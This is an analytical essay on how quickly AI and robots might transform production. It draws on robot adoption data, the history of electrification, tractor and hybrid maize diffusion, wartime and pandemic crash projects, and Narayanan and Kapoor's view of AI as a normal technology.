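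Half of this manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange the job to suit the machine. A screwdriving station, for example, can detect a crooked screw from the resistance. About a third is outdoor work such as construction. The rest is installation, maintenance and repair, which Binder considers the hardest to automate because breakdowns vary and often happen in cramped places.

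Rodney Brooks, a prominent roboticist, doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn general dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and current methods do little to reproduce them. Binder agrees that robot hands are far worse than human ones but thinks most jobs don't need anything better. People farm, weld and work in construction with artificial arms that end in a simple two-fingered hook. Engineers can also attach a tool such as a hammer directly to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't have to grip it.

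This answer is good for factory work but weaker for repairs. A technician reconnecting a plug behind a pump, for example, relies on touch because she can't see the plug. Binder guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few per cent of tasks, particularly work done by feel and handling floppy things such as cables. He hasn't checked construction work task by task. People would have to do the tasks machines couldn't until engineers redesigned the equipment, and plenty of workers would be free to do them.

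Another objection, from Bara (2025) in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, is that physical work may take far more computing than mental work. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often harder for computers than mathematics. In Bara's illustrative economy, computers could take over mental work after about 12 years but physical work only after 92.

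The example depends heavily on its assumptions. Bara assumes computing power grows by about 22% a year. If it doubled every year, the 92 years would become 27. He also assumes that an hour of physical work takes about 280 times as much computing as Binder's central estimate implies. At that rate, one working robot would occupy about nine of Binder's $425,000 servers, far more than today's laundry-folding robots use. Still, Binder's pessimistic case allows for only ten times his central figure, while his own source's range for the human brain spans a factor of 10,000.

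### Robots in 2026

The world's factories are adding robots steadily, but far more slowly than they would in an industrial explosion. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China. That was 11% more than the year before. The number in use grew by 9% to five million, a rate that would double the total in about eight years. The IFR, which represents the robot industry, doesn't forecast an explosion either. It expects annual installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

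People still do most factory work. According to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), manufacturers have an average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea has the highest ratio, with more than one robot for every ten employees.

Since 2001, robots at a plant near Mount Fuji have assembled other robots around the clock for the Japanese company FANUC, according to IMD's *Beyond Chatbots*. The plant shows that assembly needn't be the bottleneck in making robots. But automating assembly didn't lead to explosive growth, because the motors, chips, metal and electricity still come from industries that need people.

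The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. Installations totaled about 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. The firm expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026, according to its *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If output kept tripling every year, it would pass 20 million a year in about five and a half years. But humanoids still use only a small fraction of the world's motors and batteries, and making millions of them a year would require new factories for the parts.

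Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone at over 40,000 for the first half of the year. Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 worldwide in the same period. Both numbers are small compared with the annual output of industrial robots.

Few of these humanoids do factory work. Counterpoint Research estimates that manufacturing took 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and warehouses and logistics took 5%. Most of the increase in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. Counterpoint has forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of installations in 2027, which would be a very sudden change. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of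 the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans." A $30,000 robot working at half human speed would be good enough if it worked all night, needed little supervision and seldom broke down.

It is hard to judge from videos what robots can do unaided, because people often control them remotely. 1X's humanoid NEO, for example, has loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry under remote control, which is evidence about its hardware but not its software. The best evidence on software in *The AI Industrial Explosion* comes from a set of household-style tasks that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in 2025, saying that robots could not yet do them. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had robots doing most of them on their own, with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder set, which no robot had completed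 when the paper was written.

Robots do best where the job varies little or the machine's controls are simple. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots moving goods around its warehouses. Waymo's driverless taxis operate in more than ten American cities, though the company has to map each new city and adapt its software first. Bundling a car's electrical wiring is still almost entirely manual, because the cables bend unpredictably and the layouts vary. Machines can cut, strip and tape the wires, but none can route a whole bundle from end to end.

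In August 2026, Binder wrote that current AI was "not close to AGI" and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. AI has advanced quickly since then in mathematics and programming, where it can practise on a computer and check its own answers. A reader of his series suggested that better simulations of the physical world would let robots practise the same way. Writing these simulations is mostly programming and physics, so AI could help long before it can do every remote job.

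## How long earlier technologies took to spread

A reliable robot would change industry only after factory owners had bought it and arranged their work around it. Diffusion of this kind took decades for most of the major inventions of the past two centuries, which is one of the main reasons to expect AI to change the economy slowly. But people often confuse three measures of the delay:

- the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country;
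- the time it takes to spread through that country, usually from 10% of potential users to 90%;
- the delay before productivity rises.

Electric power reached American factories quickly but took decades to spread through them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motor driving factory machines to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power, so the adoption lag was about a year. Motors then took three decades to go from less than 5% of the power driving factory machines to 78%. Manufacturing productivity began to grow quickly only after 1919, some 36 years after the first motor.

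### From invention to first use

The best-known estimate of the adoption lag comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, later covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. This is only a partial check on the earlier figure, because the later study used much the same method and reused older data.

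The method doesn't require anyone to know when the first telephone reached Peru. It infers the date from how telephone use grew afterwards. In simplified form:

log of use = country's level + steady trend + b × ln(years since invention − adoption lag)

The last term rises steeply at first and then flattens. If b is 1, it adds about 10% a year to growth ten years after adoption and 2% a year after fifty years. A country where telephones are multiplying quickly therefore probably adopted them recently. The country's level captures how heavily people use the technology once they have it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced ones.

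The estimates are rough. Only 57% of the country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise results, and some of those seem to reflect when the records begin. The data on electric cars start in 2010, 37 years after the prototype that the economists count as the invention, and the average estimated lag is also 37 years, with hardly any variation. For tractors, about half of the countries have a lag of 69 years, which would mean that dozens of countries got their first tractors in 1961.

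A world average also overstates the delay in leading countries. Only 347 of the 1,275 usable estimates come from the 17 advanced economies. The average lag for tractors is 65 years, which implies adoption in 1957, but American farmers had already replaced most of their horses by then. Based on the trends Fink and colleagues fitted, a technology invented in 1900 would have taken about 23 years to reach a typical advanced economy and 35 years to reach a typical developing one. The shorter figure is more relevant to the first economic effects of AI.

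Most newer technologies have arrived faster:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Lag for the fastest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 117 | 35 or less |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 or less |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 or less |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 or less |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 or less |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 or less |
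| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 or less |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 or less |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | less than 0 |

A lag cannot be below zero, so the method is imprecise for very fast technologies. The 4G figure also measures how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. Operators could put much of the 4G equipment on masts they already had.

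Gaps between countries in how much they use a technology have narrowed faster for newer technologies. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that these gaps narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend, because both existed for decades before they were cheap enough for most uses. A recent invention can therefore still spread slowly if it needs expensive equipment, which suggests that robots may take longer to spread than AI software. For that software, the adoption lag matters little compared with the other two delays, because people in most countries can use a new model over the internet as soon as a company releases it.

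### Spreading through a country

Within a country, the share of people using a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of a new kind of maize seed across the United States. The usual formula is:

share of users = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, a sets when the rise begins, and b sets its speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, so a technology with b = 0.2 takes about 22 years.

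*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014), a study of whether American farmers were slow to adopt tractors, collects earlier findings on how long other technologies took to spread. In one study of 265 innovations, most took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Steam locomotives took 54 years, diesel locomotives took 25, and hybrid maize took 4 to 12, depending on the region.

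Economists explain the S-shape in two main ways, which have different implications for AI. In the first, some firms gain more from a technology than others, and each adopts it when the price falls far enough to make it worthwhile. Cheaper production would then speed up the spread directly. In the second, firms wait to see how the technology works for their neighbours. A lower price would help less, because firms would still need time to see convincing results.

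### How factories switched to electricity

In 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the power that drove machines in American factories. A typical factory had one large engine, which turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

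At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. From the 1890s, some factories switched to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. They could then stop one group while the others kept running, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But energy made up at most about 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

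The largest benefits came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Devine explains that this often took five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But owners could now arrange the machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, they could install cranes and skylights. A faulty motor also stopped only one machine. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised reports from factories whose output had risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same space, machinery and workers. These reports probably came from the most satisfied users, but they explain why managers came to care more about output than about saving coal.

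Unit drive didn't become the usual arrangement until the 1920s, partly because toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors, and engineers were still asking for a complete redesign. Power was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it. And few owners wanted to throw away equipment that still worked.

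### The productivity surge of the 1920s

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, link the switch to electricity with a sudden rise in productivity growth. They treat electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in them. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause must have been something most factories had in common.

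Electrification was one of several causes of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to other prices. Firms therefore had a stronger reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. More of the young people they hired had been to high school, and high investment paid for new buildings designed around electric power. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that earlier studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electrification.

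Britain electrified later than the United States, but faster. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. David and Wright explain that a country adopting a technology later can copy the finished version without repeating the first country's mistakes. But British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, so faster diffusion didn't bring an equally large gain.

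### What happened in individual mills

National figures can't show whether electricity made factories more productive or whether the more productive factories electrified first. To separate the two, Damron used state reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. He compared productivity changes in mills that electrified with those in mills that didn't. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%.

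Mills that used only electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water power produced only about 1% more. This suggests that much of the benefit came from replacing the whole system. The evidence is weaker than for the main result because it comes from comparing different mills, some of which may have had better managers.

Even a 9% gain is small compared with the 76% rise in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s. Other industries may have gained more. Output per worker rose by about 25% with electrification in a sample of non-textile factories that Damron could follow over time. New factories could also gain more than old ones, because their owners could design the whole building around motors.

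New mills adopted electricity sooner, and after 1915 nearly all of them started with it. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 didn't use electricity. Three of the 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electric power.

It made sense to install electricity in a new mill but keep steam in an old one. Suppose a steam mill costs $80 per bale of cloth to run, and an electric mill costs $60 per bale to run plus $30 per bale for the building and machines. An owner who has already paid for a steam mill would keep it, because running it costs $80 a bale and an electric replacement would cost $90. Someone building a new mill would pay the $30 either way, and would choose electricity at $90 over steam at $110. If construction costs fell to $15 a bale, the electric mill would cost $75, and the first owner would replace the steam mill even though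 it still worked.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general rule that owners replace working equipment when the full cost of the new equipment falls below the running cost of the old. The North Carolina mills fit this rule, since mills with steam engines were more likely to electrify than those with water wheels, which cost very little to run.

### Tractors and hybrid maize

Slow adoption can also be the best choice for the people adopting. American farmers had about 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so price alone doesn't seem to explain why farmers didn't buy them sooner. One earlier study concluded that for every Corn Belt farmer who had a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one.

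Manuelli and Seshadri disagree, estimating that the quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer who waited got a much better machine for a similar price. Wages also mattered, because working with horses took more labour than working with tractors. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread fastest.

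The economists built a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and workers, and can easily borrow money and learn new methods. Given the actual prices and wages, it predicts roughly the number of tractors that farmers used. If wages stay at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and if tractors never improve, it predicts far too few. The economists set the model's parameters to match the figures for 1910 and 1960, so its accuracy in those years is weak evidence for it, but it also does well in the years between. This shows that farmers choosing what was most profitable could explain the delay, although it doesn't rule out that some also lacked credit.

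Tractors also changed as they spread. Gross finds in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they could do, but spread to other crops and tasks only after manufacturers made them more versatile. A national average combines the fast spread in some uses with the long wait for a suitable machine in others.

Hybrid maize, which comes from crossing selected lines of the plant, had a similar problem. It yields 15% to 20% more than ordinary maize, but Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, points out that breeders had to develop separate hybrids to suit each region's growing season and pests. Parts of Iowa reached 10% hybrid seed in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia didn't until after 1948. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so the delay wasn't simply due to more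 cautious farmers.

Seed companies had started with the areas where they expected the most profit. Farmers also switched faster where they had more to gain. A 20% increase adds ten bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only four on an acre that yields 20. Even in Iowa, most farmers tried the new seed on a small part of their land first.

### Which delays AI could shorten

These cases support several explanations for slow diffusion, and AI wouldn't affect them all equally.

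| Cause of delay | Example | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Durable old equipment | Steam mills that still worked | Yes, if it makes replacements much cheaper or helps engineers adapt old machines |
| Missing complementary inventions | Machine tools designed for belts | Yes for design, less for networks that people must build |
| Lack of skills | Electrified factories needed workers who could learn new routines | Yes, by guiding workers or doing some of the work |
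| Lack of finance | Small owners electrified later than corporations | Only indirectly, by lowering costs or raising returns |
| Reorganisation | The largest gains required a new factory layout | Yes for planning, less for getting people to accept it |
| Early versions that didn't pay | Tractors before the 1940s | Yes, though rapid improvement can also make buyers wait |
| Need for local versions | Hybrid maize in the South | Yes, where tests are quick |

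AI would probably help most with complementary inventions. Redesigning a lathe to run on its own motor, for example, is an engineering task, and AI could produce and check many designs at once. The power grid would have been harder to speed up. In North Carolina, factories within about 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, while those farther away gained little from the plant until somebody built transmission lines. AI could have planned the lines, but crews would still have had to build them.

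Finance is harder for AI to change. In 1915, corporate-owned factories were about 9 percentage points more likely to use electricity than single-owner factories in the same industry. The difference fell to 3 points when Damron also accounted for how much capital each had invested, so access to money seems to have mattered more than legal form. AI could help a small owner prepare a convincing loan application, but if every factory wanted robots at once, lenders would still have to choose which ones to fund.

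Faster progress can even delay purchases. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 now and will cost $20,000 next year. Waiting saves $10,000, so a buyer should wait if they expect the robot to earn $8,000 in the meantime, but buy now if they expect it to earn $50,000. Waiting would make no sense for the robots Binder imagines, which earn back their price in six weeks. It would make sense for a robot that needed constant supervision, so early robots that are only slightly better than workers may sell slowly.

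Falling wages could also slow the spread of a technology. When farm wages fell in the early 1930s, farmers had less reason to replace horses with tractors. If AI took over office work and many office workers moved into manual jobs, wages for those jobs might fall, and a robot that did the same work would then save its owner less money.

These obstacles, like the slow stages of a project, can be bottlenecks. Even a mill owner with plenty of money couldn't electrify cheaply in a town without power lines.

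### How far the comparison with AI holds

The historical samples are biased towards inventions that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that became widespread in both rich and poor countries, which excluded inventions that never spread. Including those would make average diffusion look even slower. AI itself has already spread widely, but a particular use of it, such as humanoid robots in factories, could still fail to spread.

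The other difference favours faster adoption, since none of these earlier technologies could help install itself. A dynamo couldn't draw up a new factory layout, for example, but AI can already do some of this kind of work. The engineers who used AI to rewrite Bun and GitHub's agent software were replacing systems that still worked, and both doubted that their companies would have paid for the rewrites without it. In software, then, AI has already changed whether replacing a working system is worth the expense, which is the calculation that kept steam mills running. It hasn't yet done so for factories, where replacing an old system also requires new buildings and machines.

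The historian Paul David compared the slow effects of computers with those of the electric dynamo. He and Wright later defended the comparison as a reason not to give up on a technology too early. But they said it can't be used to predict how fast computers will spread and doesn't guarantee a later surge in productivity, because both depend on decisions people haven't made yet.

The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from early data, before growth slows. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Theodore Modis, a forecaster who fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s. In 2005 he expected use to level off at about 72%, though he called this only a rough idea. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

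## When large projects were built and deployed quickly

Most technologies took decades to spread, but governments and companies have occasionally finished very large projects in months, without advanced AI. These projects help distinguish delays caused by physical limits from delays caused by how people organise, pay for and approve the work. They also show what the speed depended on, including some conditions that can't apply to every project at once.

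### Liberty ships

By 1940 German submarines were sinking dozens of British freighters. That September, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*, British shipbuilders went to the United States with their own plans and permission to buy sixty replacements from American yards. Their visit led to the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel. *Relative Efficiency*, a wartime comparison of shipyards, says the US Maritime Commission chose it because it was easy to standardise and build. The Commission ordered 312 from nine yards between March and May 1941.

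The United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1946) gives the average time to build one:

| When | Days per ship |
|---|---|
| First ships, late 1941 | about 245 |
| June 1942 | 122 |
| December 1942 | 55 |
| December 1943 | 39 |

The yards delivered two Liberty ships in 1941, 542 in 1942 and 1,232 in 1943. They all built nearly the same ship, welded the steel instead of riveting it, and made large sections separately before joining them. Crews worked around the clock, seven days a week. Maritime Reporter (2014) puts the cost at $2 million per ship at first and under $1.7 million later, so the 2,587 ships delivered by June 1945 cost roughly $4–5 billion.

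Shorter build times also raised throughput, because a yard has room for a limited number of unfinished ships. Building 1,232 ships a year would mean having about 830 under construction at any time if each took 245 days, but about 150 if each took 45 days.

According to Maritime Reporter, build times fell by more than four-fifths, while welding and similar changes cut the hours of labour per ship by only about a third. Much of the remaining reduction in build time must have come from having more people work on each ship at once and from making parts in advance. If build time is counted from when a ship takes its place in the yard, it leaves out the time workers had already spent on a finished bow section.

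Economists have often used Liberty ships as an example of learning by doing, in which workers get faster through practice. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used records in the National Archives and found that the estimated rate of learning fell once he accounted for investment in the yards. Practice still mattered, but a yard with the same experience and no new cranes would have improved less. Thompson also found evidence that part of the gain in productivity came from lower quality.

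The programme as a whole took far longer than 39 days. Nine months passed between the first orders and the first deliveries, and the Allies had replaced their shipping losses only by the end of 1943. The Commission had begun rebuilding the merchant fleet as early as 1937, when ten American yards could build ocean-going ships. By the end of 1941 there were forty such yards.

Across all types of ship, the Commission's deliveries rose from 1.2 million tons of carrying capacity in 1941 to 19.3 million in 1943, doubling about every six months. That is faster than the 14-month doubling time Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. But shipyards, unlike an economy growing as a whole, could take steel and workers from the rest of the country, and millions of Americans were still unemployed in 1941.

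Even this programme had to wait for some equipment. Faster ships needed turbines, and the Commission couldn't get enough until the start of 1944, when manufacturers had expanded their plants. The Liberty programme was fast partly because the Commission had settled for a slower ship.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within a day of the release of the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that production for human trials began within five days of the release and that the first volunteer received a dose 66 days after it.

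The dates in Clinical OMICs' *Moderna Charts Fast Track of SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine to Clinical Trials* show how the company and its government partners spent the 63 days after they settled on the final sequence:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Making the first batch | 25 |
| Testing the batch and shipping it | 17 |
| Waiting for the FDA to finish its review | 9 |
| Getting from clearance to the first dose | 12 |

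The design took a day because the researchers had already learned, while studying the related disease MERS, that two small changes hold the MERS virus's spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs. They made the same two changes to the new virus's protein. The production method also already existed. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that the body's cells use to make the protein. Manufacturers can produce such a vaccine in weeks, whereas producing the protein itself for a trial typically takes more than a year.

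This preparation took little money but a lot of time. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) traced $31.9 billion of American public spending on these vaccines up to March 2022. About 1% of it, $337 million, was spent before the pandemic, over 35 years. Some 92% went on buying doses, some of which the government committed to buy before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

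Testing took most of 2020. Americans outside the trials received their first doses on 14 December, about eleven months after the release of the sequence. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how six vaccine developers in the government's programme saved time. They ran phases of their trials in parallel, and every company that had begun Phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing Phase 1. At least half began human trials before completing certain animal studies, sometimes relying on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company took three weeks to review its Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3, a step it said would normally take six months.

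That last saving is the clearest evidence that ordinary lead times contain delays with no physical cause, since the time people take to read a report doesn't depend on patients' biology. Other savings involved accepting less evidence. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines for emergency use after a median of two months of follow-up, while an application for a full licence typically includes at least six months of safety data.

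The pandemic also shortened the trials because so many people were catching the disease. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections to give a clear answer, and 15,000 participants receive a placebo. If 0.5% of them catch the disease each month, the placebo group reaches 150 cases in two months. If only 0.05% catch it, the same trial takes 20 months. More money or intelligence would not have made participants catch a rare disease any sooner.

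Companies began large-scale manufacturing before they had trial results, and the government had committed about $13 billion to the programme by the end of 2020. Production still became the bottleneck. The programme's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, the two companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million. Some supplies that used to arrive within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. WGCU (2021) reported that Pfizer kept lowering its delivery estimates, and that its first contract, worth nearly $2 billion, required so little reporting that officials didn't know how many doses to expect.

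To help vaccine makers get scarce supplies, the government gave 18 of their supply contracts priority over other customers' orders, so those customers had to wait. One contract manufacturer used capacity it had reserved for Tepezza, the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, to make vaccines instead. CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* reports that about 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months.

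### Tesla's factory in Shanghai

Tesla's Shanghai car factory shows how fast construction can go in peacetime. China's state news agency counted 168 working days from the permits to the connection of electric power, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. That is nearly eight months at five working days a week, but people often say that Tesla built the factory in 168 days, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* does. The error doesn't affect Binder's main growth rates, because they assume that a factory takes a year.

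Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that its Shanghai factory was built in ten months, with groundbreaking in January 2019 and the plant ready for production in October. It had equipment to make 150,000 cars a year but was still waiting for its final manufacturing licence. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) gives the cost as $2 billion. Tesla says it spent about 65% less per unit of capacity than on its American production lines for the same car, so building quickly didn't cost more in this case.

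Tesla was building a second version of something it already knew how to make. It also had unusual help from the Chinese government, which changed its rules to let a foreign company own a car factory outright. State banks lent money, and an analyst who followed the company told Bloomberg Businessweek he was surprised by how quickly officials approved the project. The plant delivered 851,000 cars in 2025, according to Lin-gang Special Area (2026), the district where it stands.

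The district has since offered other projects a simplified approval process, and Tesla used it for a second factory, which makes large batteries. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) gives the cost as 1.45 billion yuan, about $200 million. China Daily's *Construction of Tesla Shanghai Megafactory in Lin-gang Special Area nears completion* (2024) reported that construction was expected to take seven months. The factory produced its first battery unit nine months after work began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*.

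This suggests the car factory's speed wasn't a single lucky event. But Tesla had been using the approval service since December 2023, five months before it broke ground, so the lead time was at least 14 months. Both projects also had the same favoured owner, and the local government has an interest in advertising how quickly it works.

Fast construction doesn't help if the equipment arrives late. Binder notes that specialised machinery can take more than a year to deliver. A data centre, for example, needs transformers and a grid connection as well as a building. If the transformers take 14 months and the building takes seven, the company can't use the building until the transformers arrive unless it finds another source of power.

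### Where the time went

| Stage | Liberty ships | Covid-19 vaccines | Shanghai car factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | British plans as a starting point | Earlier research on MERS | A car already in production |
| Development | Little needed for a simple ship | Overlapping trials, quick reviews, shorter follow-up | Little needed for a familiar production line |
| Production | Standard parts, new yards, work around the clock | Manufacturing before results, public money, priority for supplies | Fast permits, loans from state banks |
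| Deployment | One buyer with urgent uses for every ship | Emergency authorisation, doses bought in advance | Quick connection to the grid |
| Adaptation | Yards switched to a faster ship from late 1943 | Trials continued after authorisation | Tesla reused the lessons in California |

In all three cases, people saved design time mainly by starting from something they already had. For the ships and the factory, this also removed most of development, which is often the longest stage for a new product. The cases are therefore better evidence of how fast people can build familiar things than of how fast they can build new ones. The vaccines, which come closest to a new product, took the most preparation.

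These are also cases that people remember because they went well. The vaccine programme gives some idea of a fairer sample, since it backed six candidates with similar urgency. By late January 2021 the FDA had authorised two of them, three were in Phase 3, and one hadn't reached Phase 3.

Even so, the savings are too large to be luck. Shipyards cut build times by a factor of six in two years, and a drug company shortened a review by a factor of about eight, so ordinary lead times must often be well above the physical minimum. This doesn't mean every project could move at emergency speed, because the urgent projects saved part of that time by making others wait. If a plant can fill only ten batches of medicine a week and moves vaccines to the front of the queue, its other customers wait longer.

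### What AI could offer ordinary projects

Of the conditions that made these projects fast, AI could supply preparation most widely. Corbett and colleagues argue that studying the 24 other virus families known to infect people would make the next response faster still. AI could do much of the vaccine design work for all of these families, and engineers could prepare standard plans for factories or water plants in the same way. But a proven design is valuable because somebody has already built it and found its faults. A thousand untested plans would be less useful than one that has worked, unless simulation became good enough to find most of the faults.

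AI could also make it sensible to overlap stages in projects that aren't emergencies. A company that starts production before its tests end will lose money if the design fails. If p is the chance that the design works, B is the value of finishing early and C is the money wasted after a failure, starting early pays when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a failure would waste $100 million. If the design has a one in three chance of working, finishing early must be worth more than $200 million to justify the risk, which may be true of a pandemic vaccine but of few other products. If AI improves the design enough to raise that chance to 80%, finishing early needs to be worth only $25 million. Better designs and predictions could give ordinary companies a reason to take risks that only governments took in 2020.

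AI would also make it easier to keep work going around the clock. Shipyards needed three shifts of people to do this, while AI can analyse trial data at any hour, and capable robots could keep a building site running. But finishing an analysis overnight saves little time if the people who have to act on it meet once a month.

AI can't give everyone priority. It could reduce the need for priority by expanding whatever is scarce, such as turbine plants or vial-filling lines, but somebody has to build that capacity first. Until then, if everyone tried to hurry, they would mostly lengthen the queues for the same equipment and raise its price.

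AI also cannot replace a buyer who badly wants the result. The American government committed $29.2 billion to buying mRNA vaccines because each month of delay meant more deaths and kept businesses closed. A town may want its water plant three years sooner but value that time at far less than the cost of ordering pumps before the tests are finished. Cheaper pumps or better tests would change that calculation, but the town council would still have to decide to take the risk.

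## Whether AI can get round organisations and rules

If a town council takes three years to approve a water plant, AI that designs the plant in a week saves the town very little time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect delays like this to spread the main effects of AI over decades. Drexler expects people to bypass many of these delays, which is the third premise of his argument.

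### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that a new AI method changes the economy only after several further steps, each with its own speed limit. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they compare it with electricity. The table below follows a talk by Narayanan with the same title.

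| Step | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Trials with and without the product | A capable product may still be unreliable |
| Adoption by individuals | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and worry about safety |
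| Diffusion through the economy | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

They expect innovation to be slow because AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now "learn by doing", as Narayanan puts it. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, and losing harms no one. A system used in a hospital learns from real patients, so its developers can expand its use only a little at a time. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, and AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

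In the 2025 essay, they say this would hold however fast AI methods improve. Narayanan (2026) is slightly less absolute in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. He doubts, though, that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think people and organisations will set the pace of change.

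Steve Newman, in *Lab vs. Life*, summarises the essay as one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep humans in charge and won't cut corners on safety. Drexler's fifth premise, about competition, bears on that choice, because a firm that drops human review may undercut a firm that keeps it.

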